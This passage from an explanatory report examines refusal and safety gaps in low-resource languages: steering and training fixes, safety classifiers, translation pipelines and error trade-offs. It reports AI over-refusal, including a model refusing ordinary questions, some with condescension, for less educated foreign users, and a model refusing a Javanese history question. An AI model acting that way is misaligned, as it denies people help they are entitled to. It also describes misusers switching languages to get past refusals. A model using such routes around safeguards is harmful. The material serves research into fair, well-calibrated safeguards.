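The method adds only 0.7% to 2.2% to the time a model takes to reply. But it requires access to the model's activations, so people who use a commercial model over the internet can't apply it. It also does little about harmful requests that the classifier flags but the model still doesn't refuse, and these were most of Qwen's remaining failures.

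### Why CAST and AdaSteer did no better than leaving the models alone

Aziz and colleagues gave the same training examples to two earlier methods that also change activations while a model runs. Mean selectivity was 33.6 with CAST and 6.8 with AdaSteer, both below the 34.0 that the models scored with no repair. Each cell in the table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order.

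| Model | No repair | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 / 10.1 | 74.2 / 11.2 | 55.7 / 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 / 5.9 | 52.5 / 30.0 | 88.8 / 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 / 13.5 | 28.9 / 13.6 | 34.2 / 22.9 |

CAST, short for Conditional Activation Steering, compares each prompt's activations with a stored direction and pushes the model toward refusing if they are similar enough. In Qwen this changed almost nothing, probably because the comparison rarely picked out the harmful prompts the model was failing to refuse. In Llama it raised the refusal rate by 20 percentage points on harmful requests and 24 on harmless ones, so it was no better than pushing at random.

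AdaSteer steers a model along two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness, without first deciding whether the prompt is harmful. It uses each prompt's activations to calculate how far to steer in each direction. If those activations shift in a low-resource language, the amounts can be wrong for every prompt. With AdaSteer, Llama refused nearly everything, while Gemma refused fewer harmful requests than before and almost five times as many harmless ones.

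The figure of 6.8 may understate AdaSteer's performance, because the team had to rebuild its directions from new data. With the directions that AdaSteer's developers released, mean selectivity was about 29, compared with about 31 for CAST with its original data. Neither result is better than leaving the models unmodified, but on this evidence AdaSteer is only slightly worse than CAST.

### Preference training in twelve European languages

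Retraining could in principle make a model better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the better reply and a harmful answer as the worse one. Language models wrote the requests and replies, and safety classifiers filtered them.

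The team started with two Llama models whose refusals other developers had already disabled, so any refusals afterwards would come mainly from the new training. They then trained the models with DPO on different mixtures of languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The "less-resourced" group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, better-resourced (%) | 8B, less-resourced (%) | 70B, better-resourced (%) | 70B, less-resourced (%) |
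|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six better-resourced | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The researchers conclude that training only in English is insufficient. The 70B results support this, since the rate in the less-resourced group was 9.1% after English-only training and 0.8% after training in all twelve languages. The 8B results do not, since the rate was lower after English-only training (3.3%) than after training in all twelve languages (6.0%).

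The comparison also mixes the number of languages with the amount of data, because the twelve-language version had twelve times as many examples. But more data doesn't fully explain the result for the 70B model. Six times as many examples, all in better-resourced languages, still left a rate of 5.2% in the less-resourced languages.

English-only training also reduced the share of replies that the 8B model gave in the user's own language, by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English prevents harm just as well as one in Slovak, but a Slovak speaker might not understand why the model won't help.

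The training barely lowered scores on Global MMLU, a test of knowledge. The 70B model averaged 73.0% before training, 72.9% after English-only training and 72.7% after training in all twelve languages. For the 8B model, the figures were 52.4%, 52.4% and 52.0%. These scores are far above what guessing would produce, so they are better evidence that the models kept their knowledge than the recalibration scores are.

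But a model can do well on a knowledge test and still refuse too many harmless requests. RefusEU trains the model only on refusals, with no examples of answering harmless questions that sound similar to harmful ones. The team also collected replies to 50 ordinary requests per language, but scored them for fluency and linguistic correctness, and a refusal can score well on both. None of these tests measures over-refusal, so they can't show whether the training improved separation, as D requires, or just made the model more likely to refuse.

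Closing the gap may make models refuse more harmless requests. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) cites a finding that models refused more harmless prompts after training on Self-Defence, a method in which a model generates its own multilingual safety examples. The paper also reports tests of five leading models of the time in the 24 official EU languages, with no attempt to close the gap. The tests found no evidence that the models refused alarming but harmless prompts more often in languages with less text. If a model showed that pattern after multilingual safety training, the training would be an obvious possible cause.

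### Would it work in Yoruba or Khmer?

RefusEU doesn't directly test this in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues class Polish, one of RefusEU's less-resourced languages, as high-resource, and even Latvian has far more text online than Yoruba or Khmer.

The team also trained separate copies of the 8B model on one language each, with discouraging results. Of the eleven languages other than English, only German, French, Czech and Slovenian did better with their own training data than with English data. The model trained in Latvian answered 8.1% of harmful requests in Latvian, while the model trained in English answered 6.2% of the same requests. For Lithuanian, the rates were 5.0% and 3.4%. Latvian training also transferred poorly to English, where the model still answered 35% of harmful requests.

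These results fit those in *The Language Barrier*, where training Llama 2 in a single low-resource language did not make it safer in any language. The quality of the training examples could partly explain both results. RefusEU depends on models that can write convincing requests and refusals in each language, and on classifiers that can check them. That would be hard to repeat in Igbo, because many models struggle to write a relevant reply in it.

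Safety training in a related language may help close the gap. RefusEU found that safety training transferred well between Polish and Czech and between Spanish and Portuguese. A low-resource language with a well-resourced relative could benefit in the same way, but many low-resource languages have no such relative.

### Copying the preference from English

*MPO* trains a model to prefer safe replies in another language as strongly as it already does in English. It measures this preference with a reward gap:

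reward gap = (log-probability of the safe reply ÷ its length) − (log-probability of the unsafe reply ÷ its length)

A log-probability is closer to zero when the model is more likely to write the reply. It is divided by the reply's length because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long. The gap is the refusal's average log-probability per token minus the harmful answer's. In the Llama model that the team tested, the gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili, so in Swahili the model was almost as likely, per token, to write the harmful answer as the refusal.

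Training then reduces this quantity for each example:

loss = (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)² + change in the model's English activations

The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed. The number β, which the team set to 1.0 or 1.5, adjusts the scale. With β = 1, the first term for the invented Swahili example is (0.05 − 1.6)², or about 2.4. Training can reduce this term by making the Swahili refusal more likely or the harmful answer less likely. The second term keeps the model from changing how it handles English.

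The researchers translated 100 preference examples into six languages, for a total of 700 including the English originals. They used the same data to train models with MPO and with ordinary DPO. The table shows the share of MultiJail prompts that models failed to refuse.

| Model | Bengali: before | Bengali: DPO | Bengali: MPO | Swahili: before | Swahili: DPO | Swahili: MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
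| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20.3 | 23.8 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 69.8 | 53.7 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 92.4 |

MPO did better than DPO in every case, and the difference was clearest for Llama in Swahili, where DPO barely helped. This is probably because MPO takes its target from the model's own behavior in English, so it depends less on translation quality. MPO also did better than DPO when the translations came from weaker software.

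The paper's attack success rates count irrelevant replies as successful attacks, so Qwen's 92.4% in Swahili overstates how often it gave harmful answers. Qwen scored 2.4 out of 10 on a test of following ordinary instructions in Swahili, and often wrote text unrelated to the request. MPO seems unable to teach a model to refuse in a language it can barely use.

The researchers tested knowledge, mathematics and following instructions over several turns. Average scores changed little for Llama and Gemma. For example, Llama's instruction-following score in Swahili went from 3.98 to 4.01. A large rise in refusals of ordinary requests would probably have lowered that score, so it is better evidence against such a rise than a multiple-choice score would be. But none of the three tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and all the training examples use harmful requests. As with RefusEU,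 the published gains could come from better separation of harmful and harmless requests, a lower threshold for refusing, or both.

In one of the paper's experiments, which replaced the English gap with a fixed number, models became safer but much less useful as that number increased.

### Filters that screen requests

Developers can update a separate safety classifier without retraining the model, and the classifier can block harmful requests that the model would fail to refuse. But a classifier that only blocks requests can't reduce the model's own over-refusal. If the model refuses 10% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 5% of the rest, 14.5% of harmless requests go unanswered.

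Classifiers are limited by the languages they cover. *PolyGuard* (2025) presents a classifier for 17 languages, none of which are among the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, including four of those six but not Amharic or Yoruba.

A classifier may also read a supported language poorly. Aziz and colleagues checked their main judge, GPT-4o-mini, by having Qwen3Guard label the same replies as refusals or non-refusals. For Qwen's replies to harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard found 1 percentage point more refusals than GPT-4o-mini in high-resource languages and 12 points more in the four low-resource ones. This tests how Qwen3Guard reads replies rather than requests, and either judge could be wrong, but the disagreement makes Qwen3Guard's labels hard to rely on in those four languages.

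*CREST* (2025) tries to cover 100 languages with training data in only 13. It sorts the languages into clusters, picks one or two high-resource languages from each, and trains a small classifier on English safety examples translated into those languages. This is much cheaper than collecting data in every language. Whether it works for a particular language depends on how well the training carries over from the high-resource languages in its cluster.

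Another approach is to train a classifier on pairs of similar requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs each category of harmful request with a harmless counterpart that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Its training data also includes harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat a language itself as a sign of harm. The larger version wrongly flagged an average of 3.5% of harmless prompts across seven benchmarks, but these were mainly in English, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would block harmless requests in Hindi or Bengali.

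Smaller classifiers built for particular languages may be a better option where computing power is scarce. In tests for *AfriGuard*, small classifiers trained on African-language data were competitive with much larger safety models, although they still did worse in African languages than in English.

### Classifiers that can't separate harm from harmless speech

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tests directly, in eleven languages, how well five open systems separate hateful messages from harmless ones that look alike, such as the same slur used as an insult and as a friendly term within a group. The systems include two recent multilingual safety classifiers. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells online safety tools, but the test messages are public.

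The measure was AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the messages less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but performance in Arabic and Hindi in Latin script stayed close to chance.

When a system is close to chance at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, lowering its threshold flags more of both, so recalibration is useless. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system more sensitive in a low-resource language, without data that helps it tell harm from ordinary speech, will silence more of that language's speakers. The problem isn't limited to languages with little text, since it also affects Arabic, which isn't low-resource by its share of Common Crawl.

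They also found that reporting only false alarms can make the language a system handles worst look the most fairly treated. A filter that flags almost nothing in Arabic will rarely block a harmless Arabic message, but it will also miss nearly all the abuse.

These tests cover hate speech rather than requests to a chatbot, and a request for help with fraud may be easier to recognize than an ambiguous slur. But similar-looking pairs are a harder test than the prompts Aziz and colleagues used, and probably a better measure of over-refusal.

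OmniGuard is a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text. Aziz and colleagues trained it on high-resource languages, then gave it the same small sets of low-resource examples as their own, simpler classifier. OmniGuard improved with these examples, but the simpler classifier matched or beat it, especially in Qwen. The comparison used F1, which combines missed harmful prompts and flagged harmless ones into one score, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts either classifier flags.

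### Translating requests into English first

Translation could help in both C and D. If the English version keeps the meaning of the request, a classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests as well as it does in English, using the English threshold. This would not require labelled safety examples in the original language.

*X-Guard* (2025) uses one component to detect the language, a second to translate anything that isn't in English, and a third to judge the English version. If a request mixes languages to disguise its content, the system translates it piece by piece.

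Translating requests into English before classifying them works only as well as the translation. Harmful details may be lost, so the classifier misses them. A harmless idiom can also become alarming when translated literally, as "killing time" might in another language. Translation is usually worst for the languages with the least text, where help is most needed. A fair test would count both kinds of error for each language, using requests that native speakers wrote, because requests translated from English are probably easier to translate back.

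Judging a request in English also doesn't help the model answer it. If a Hausa speaker's question passes the filter, the model still has to understand the Hausa and reply in it. Some systems therefore translate the answer as well. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested this on ordinary requests, using another model to translate them into English and translate the replies back. In the less-resourced European languages, translation made the 8B Llama model's replies more fluent and correct. The 70B model gained little because it already wrote these languages well.

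Telling a model to "think in English" is one of the few fixes that could reduce off-target answers as well as unsafe ones, but the answers may lose local knowledge. Kanepajs and colleagues cite research suggesting that this instruction can make a model safer but less effective where the language itself matters. For example, the model could give a fluent, harmless but wrong answer to a question about a Swahili proverb or the wording of a Latvian contract.

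## Do speakers of low-resource languages get worse protection, worse service, or both?

Speakers of low-resource languages often get both worse protection and worse service, but the worse service comes mainly from poor answers rather than extra refusals. If a developer makes a model stricter, it might give fewer harmful answers in Yoruba, but its unclear answers won't become clearer, and it may start refusing questions it used to answer well.

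Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for "both" in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper based on a review of 207 studies. They describe a "dual curse" of more harmful content and less useful replies. As evidence of less useful replies, they cite a 20-point drop in how well models follow instructions in low-resource languages, and they also blame safety rules that misclassify harmless local questions. The drop is evidence of worse service but not of over-refusal, because a model can fail to follow an instruction without refusing it. The paper opens with GPT-5 refusing a Javanese-speaking student's question about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66 while answering the same question in English. The source it cites can't support this example because it dates from 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5.

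### Who bears the cost of each error

| People affected | Model refuses a harmless request | Model answers a harmful request | Model answers a harmless request badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers with legitimate requests | Go without help | May get dangerous advice, including about self-harm | Go without help, or act on bad advice |
| Others in their communities | Lose out if they depend on the person asking | Face fraud, harassment or incitement in their own language | Lose out if they depend on the person asking |
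| People anywhere | No direct cost | Face crimes or attacks that the answer made easier | No direct cost |

Over-refusal in a language harms only the people who use that language and those who rely on them, such as a child whose parent asks about a fever, while unsafe compliance can harm anyone. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to know Zulu, because software can translate an English request into Zulu and the reply back into English. If a developer makes a model stricter in Zulu, Zulu speakers are the ones who have more legitimate questions refused, while much of the benefit may go to people who have never used the language.

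The danger to people elsewhere depends on how well the model writes the language. A technical answer can lose crucial details when the model writes it in poor Zulu and software then translates it back. A misuser therefore gains most from languages in which the model is fluent but rarely refuses.

With self-harm, the person asking is also the person at risk. In a low-resource language, a model might give someone in distress information that it would have withheld in English, where it might have offered support. A bare refusal would also fail to help them. A system can also misread the words and miss the danger. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) examined machine translations of Arabic tweets about mental health. The software translated a two-word post meaning "I have anxiety" as "I feel tight". It shortened another post, which expressed suicidal thoughts, to "I kill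 myself", which an English reader could take to mean that the writer was trying very hard. The study didn't test chatbots, and Arabic has far more text online than Yoruba does. But a chatbot that translated messages into English before screening them could make the same mistakes.

Misuse in a local language mostly harms people who live alongside its speakers. Social media gives some idea of how this happens, although its moderation systems judge people's posts rather than a chatbot's answers. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20*, describes a former TikTok moderator in Kenya who spoke Amharic but had to review videos in languages he didn't understand, such as Luo and Dinka. If nothing looked wrong, he usually left a video up unless many people had reported it. Chamisa also describes a Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili and temporarily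 lost his account without ever learning why. TikTok removed 592,000 videos from Kenya in the second quarter of 2025, but Chamisa doesn't report how many were removed by mistake, or how often this happens in English. These cases show that the same community can face both missed harmful posts and wrongful penalties, but not that either error is more common there.

### Questions in Persian about the Iran war

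Some answers give worse protection and worse service at the same time. In *Lost in Translation: How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism*, the Anti-Defamation League (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok between March 9 and 30, 2026, shortly after war broke out between the United States and Iran. Researchers wrote eight questions that an ordinary user might ask after seeing conspiracy theories about the war, and asked each one ten times in English and ten times in Persian.

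All four chatbots were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question used a word meaning "Jewlike", a common insult in Persian. In English, Gemini called the term antisemitic and, in at least one reply, refused to answer. In Persian, it usually treated the question as one about national interests and strategy. Answers like these can harm Jewish people who don't speak Persian or use the chatbot.

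Persian speakers also got less information. The researchers counted nearly 300 links in ChatGPT's English answers and none in its Persian ones. When asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini mentioned American casualties in English, but in Persian it described what might happen if a war began. None of this would count as over-refusal, because the chatbots answered.

The ADL, an advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, wrote the questions and judged the answers itself. It gives no error rates for the chatbots' handling of antisemitism, so the size of the difference is unknown. Some of its judgments are also open to dispute. For example, it called a Persian answer from Gemini vague for saying that many observers think the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes is sometimes blurred in Iran's official media. The ADL compared the English answers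 with machine translations of the Persian ones, and a native speaker checked only 20 responses. It reports 800 responses, but eight questions asked ten times in two languages on four chatbots would produce 640.

The missing links and outdated answers are stronger evidence because they depend less on judgments about what is antisemitic. But Persian is a medium-resource language by its share of Common Crawl, so the test can't show what speakers of Tigrinya or Khmer would get. The ADL suggests that Persian text online repeats antisemitic tropes more often than it challenges them. If so, the content of the text matters as well as the amount.

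### Health errors in Tigrinya

Rina Chandran's September 2026 article for the news site Rest of World, *AI safety is designed in the West, and failing users everywhere*, gives examples of machine translation errors involving Tigrinya, a language with about 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the passage quoted in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis," "gonorrhea" into "diabetes," and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides."

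Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) found the same mistakes in an earlier study, *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, half from public health information and half from hospital discharge notes. Native speakers rated the clinical risk of each translation, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings. In each language, more than 17% of the mistranslations in the discharge notes posed a high clinical risk. One translation reversed an instruction not to put weight on an injury, and an Amharic translation left out the name of an antibiotic.

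These errors came from Google Translate, and the team deliberately chose sentences likely to be mistranslated. The sentences contained many medical terms, and some changed considerably when the software translated them into the other language and back. The results are good evidence that such mistakes can happen, but they don't show how often a chatbot would make them in ordinary conversation.

The antibiotics example has spread widely. Digital Trends used it in an article about chatbots misunderstanding people's languages. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentioned it in a preliminary report. These accounts very probably all come from the Google Translate study, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

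A chatbot that made the same mistake would give a dangerous answer to a harmless question. A stricter refusal setting would be a poor remedy, because the model would have to detect that its own Tigrinya was unreliable, which is a different task from detecting a harmful request. Some medical answers in HealMed received low safety scores, which suggests that the problem extends to chatbots.

### Can speakers switch to English?

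Many people who speak a low-resource language also know English, and switching to it has advantages and may also be cheaper. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* puts the cost of using AI in less common languages at up to five times the cost in English. Companies often charge by the token, and models break text in some scripts into many more tokens.

But people who can't write English would have to translate their questions first. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives examples of Gemini's translations into English from Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language. A question about whether someone was short of breath became "Is it okay if your breath runs out?" A sentence about ways of measuring mortality became one about tricks for inflating the death toll. These are among the worst examples. Translations from Lingala and Oromo were considerably better, though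 only just usable.

People who write in English may still get worse answers if their English or background is unusual. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions in English on science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. One biography, written in broken English, described a man from a Russian village with little schooling. Another described an Indian astrophysicist whose English was also imperfect. The table shows how often the models chose no answer.

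| User described | Claude 3 Opus: refused (%) | GPT-4: refused (%) | Llama 3 8B: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude 3 Opus refused 11% of questions when a biography presented the user as a less educated foreigner, about three times its rate without a biography. It refused to answer some of these users' questions about nuclear power, anatomy and women's health that it answered for others, including one about when ovulation usually occurs. Of its refusals to less educated users, 44% contained condescending or mocking language.

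Imperfect English and low education led to the refusals only in combination, and only in Claude. Claude refused educated foreign users at almost its normal rate, and less educated Americans got slightly fewer refusals than users with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users slightly less often than they refused users with no biography. NDTV, reporting on the study after its presentation at a conference in January 2026, incorrectly said that all three models refused these users more often.

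Besides the refusals, non-native speakers got less accurate answers from all three models to the questions about common misconceptions. Another experiment compared biographies that differed only in education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian but 69.3% for a less educated one. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.4%.

Companies have since replaced all three models several times. The researchers acknowledge that most of the biographies were invented and may be caricatures. Few people would give a chatbot this kind of biography before asking a question, although one with a memory feature might learn similar details over time. The study shows that switching to English did not guarantee equal treatment in 2024, but the 11% figure is weak evidence about current chatbots.

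In a newer test of the filters used around models, Lucas and colleagues ran 20 safety classifiers on harmful content in 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, the classifiers averaged 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. The worst result, for White Zimbabwean English, was 27 points below standard American English. Training on the dialects almost eliminated the overall gap, but the classifiers still missed harmful content more often in six dialects. The test covers dialects rather than learners' English, and it doesn't measure how often a chatbot refuses.

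Lucas and colleagues argue that false refusals push people to use a different language, which leaves less text in their own for future models to learn from. Useless answers would probably have the same effect. If many people switch, models could also improve more slowly in the languages they switch from.

### The case for strictness in every language

Someone determined to misuse a model can try several languages and use whichever works, so the model's protection against that person depends on its weakest languages rather than its average. Suppose a model answers 35% of harmful requests in each of four languages, and success in one language is independent of success in the others. Someone who tries all four will get an answer 82% of the time. If the developer reduces the rate to 5% in three of the languages, that person still succeeds 44% of the time. Reducing it to 5% in all four lowers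 the person's success rate to 19%.

The Frontier Model Forum uses similar reasoning in its advice on testing for weapons and advanced cyber risks. It recommends a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It also recommends that jailbreak tests cover more languages than other tests, because an attacker can exploit a language that few people use with the model. This advice is about testing and does not call for models to refuse more.

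Strict refusals work less well as a general policy. A developer that tightens refusals in most languages may only send misusers to the languages it missed. Jailbreaks in English can also work, as Deng and colleagues found with ChatGPT in 2023. Misusers can therefore get around a strict policy more easily than, for example, a Hausa speaker with a health question, who may have nowhere else to go.

Not everyone will switch languages to get around a refusal. A local scammer may write only in their victims' language, and someone else may get dangerous advice by accident. A stricter setting would help more in these cases, but how much depends on what the answer adds. For weapons and cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring how much more someone can do with the model than without it. It also notes that the same answer can be more dangerous in a country with few controls on biological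 materials.

### Equal error rates across languages

Another approach is to require a model to make each kind of error equally often in every language. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning call this equalised odds. For refusals, it has two conditions:

refusal rate on harmful requests in language B = refusal rate on harmful requests in English

refusal rate on harmless requests in language B = refusal rate on harmless requests in English

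Both conditions are necessary. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests in both English and language B would satisfy the first condition, even if it refused 5% of harmless requests in English and 40% in language B.

The standard is appealing because it doesn't let a developer improve one error rate by quietly worsening the other. But changing the threshold can meet the standard only if the model separates harmful from harmless requests as well in language B as in English. In the earlier example, both error rates were 6.7% in English, but in language D, where the model separated the requests less well, the best compromise was 15.9% for both.

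To equalize the odds without improving the model in D, the developer would have to make it worse in English. Reversing about 11% of its English decisions at random would raise both English error rates to 15.9%. This would hurt English speakers without helping speakers of D. Equal error rates are therefore a sensible goal for improving a model, but a poor rule for choosing how strict it should be in the meantime.

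Equal refusal rates can also hide differences in how useful the answers are. Equalised odds measures only whether the model refuses, so an off-target answer to a harmless question counts the same as a helpful one. In TukaBench, for example, models refused fewer harmless prompts in Yoruba than in English but also gave fewer useful answers.

Lucas and colleagues propose a more practical standard. Developers would publish the rates of successful attacks and false refusals for each language, using matched prompts that fluent speakers have checked. They would also report how far each language's rates differ from those for English and which language has the largest gap. These figures would show whether a company had closed one gap by widening another, though not how large a gap is acceptable. A separate count of off-target answers would make the comparison more useful.

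### What a stricter setting costs

Suppose people writing in language D send a model 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless but sensitive ones, such as a question about how much of a medicine is dangerous for a child. These numbers are invented, and the error rates come from the earlier example.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original (threshold 1.5) | 309 | 1,340 |
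| Balanced (threshold 1.0) | 159 | 3,180 |
| Strict (threshold 0.5) | 67 | 6,180 |

Switching from the original setting to the strict one cuts the miss rate from 30.9% to 6.7% and prevents 242 harmful answers. It also raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 6.7% to 30.9%, which adds 4,840 refusals, or 20 for each harmful answer prevented. The change is worthwhile only if the average harmful answer does more than 20 times as much damage as the average refusal.

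As the model gets stricter, it refuses more requests for each harmful answer it prevents. Moving from the original setting to the balanced one prevents 150 harmful answers, with about 12 more refusals for each. Moving from the balanced setting to the strict one prevents another 92, with about 33 more refusals for each. A developer might reasonably make the first change but not the second.

Several facts could change this verdict:

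- **The mix of requests.** With 200 harmless requests for every harmful one, the strict setting would add 200 refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. With equal numbers, it would add only one.
- **How well the model separates requests.** In language C, where recalibration restored English accuracy, preventing the same 242 answers would add about 1,220 refusals, or 5 each.
- **Whether misusers try again.** If half of the people behind the 242 requests got an answer in another language, the cost would double to 40 refusals for each answer prevented.
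- **Whether the answers are usable.** Suppose only a quarter of the 242 answers would have been usable, and only a third of the 4,840 refused questions would have got a helpful answer. The strict setting would then prevent about 60 usable harmful answers and cost about 1,610 helpful ones, or 27 each.

The best-documented fix looks much better than the strict setting in language D. In six low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues raised refusals by 23.3 percentage points on harmful requests and 2.8 points on harmless ones. With the same mix of requests, that would mean refusing 233 more harmful requests and 560 more harmless ones, or about 2.4 harmless requests for each harmful one. The number of harmless requests refused per harmful answer prevented would probably be higher, because their harmless prompts weren't sensitive questions and some of the new refusals may have replaced unusable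 replies.

### Different thresholds for health and weapons

A single ratio of 20 wrongful refusals to one harmful answer hides large differences between topics. Refusing to help 20 people write about a bomb in a novel does little harm compared with helping one person build a real bomb. But refusing to tell 20 parents whether a dose is dangerous may do more harm in total than one harmful answer, particularly if there is no doctor nearby.

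A developer could take this into account by refusing a request when the expected harm of answering is greater than the expected harm of refusing. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the rule is:

refuse if p × cost of a harmful answer > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong refusal

If a harmful answer to a certain kind of health question is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the model should refuse when the chance that its answer would be harmful is above 20%. If a harmful answer about weapons is 999 times as bad, it should refuse when that chance is above 0.1%. These ratios are invented, but they show why one threshold for every topic is likely to be too strict for health or too lenient for weapons.

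This also spares most users the extra refusals that a strict setting causes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 500 of the 20,000 harmless ones are about weapons. Applying the strict setting only to weapons requests would prevent about 12 harmful answers, add about 121 refusals, and leave the other 19,500 harmless requests unaffected.

Of the three approaches, weighing errors by topic best fits how the harms are distributed. It lets a model be strict in every language on topics where one answer could harm many people, without giving worse service to everyone who asks about health in Hausa. It is also the hardest to apply in a low-resource language, because the model has to identify the topic and estimate p accurately. If the model confuses the Tigrinya words for two diseases, or its harm scores are too low in Amharic, the rule will use the wrong numbers. Developers would need to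 check those estimates in each language before relying on them.

Companies also have to decide how serious each kind of error is. Elizabeth Orembo, a fellow at the think tank Research ICT Africa, told Rest of World that large technology companies concentrate on risks such as deception and bioweapons, and pay less attention to language failures and to whether affected communities can seek a remedy. Companies have reason to fear the publicity when a chatbot helps with a weapon, but a refused question in Igbo is much less likely to attract attention, so they could easily underestimate the harm it does.

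Lucas and colleagues would apply universal standards only to the gravest harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons, and let affected communities define the rest. People who speak a language know better than a distant company which questions are ordinary and which insults are dangerous. But they may disagree among themselves, and a majority could label a minority's political questions as harmful. Governments may also want to influence the definitions. Lucas and colleagues cite a finding that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove speech they disfavor. They propose also measuring false refusals, so that overly broad rules count against a model. That works only if the people choosing the harmless test questions are free to include questions that a government or local majority dislikes.
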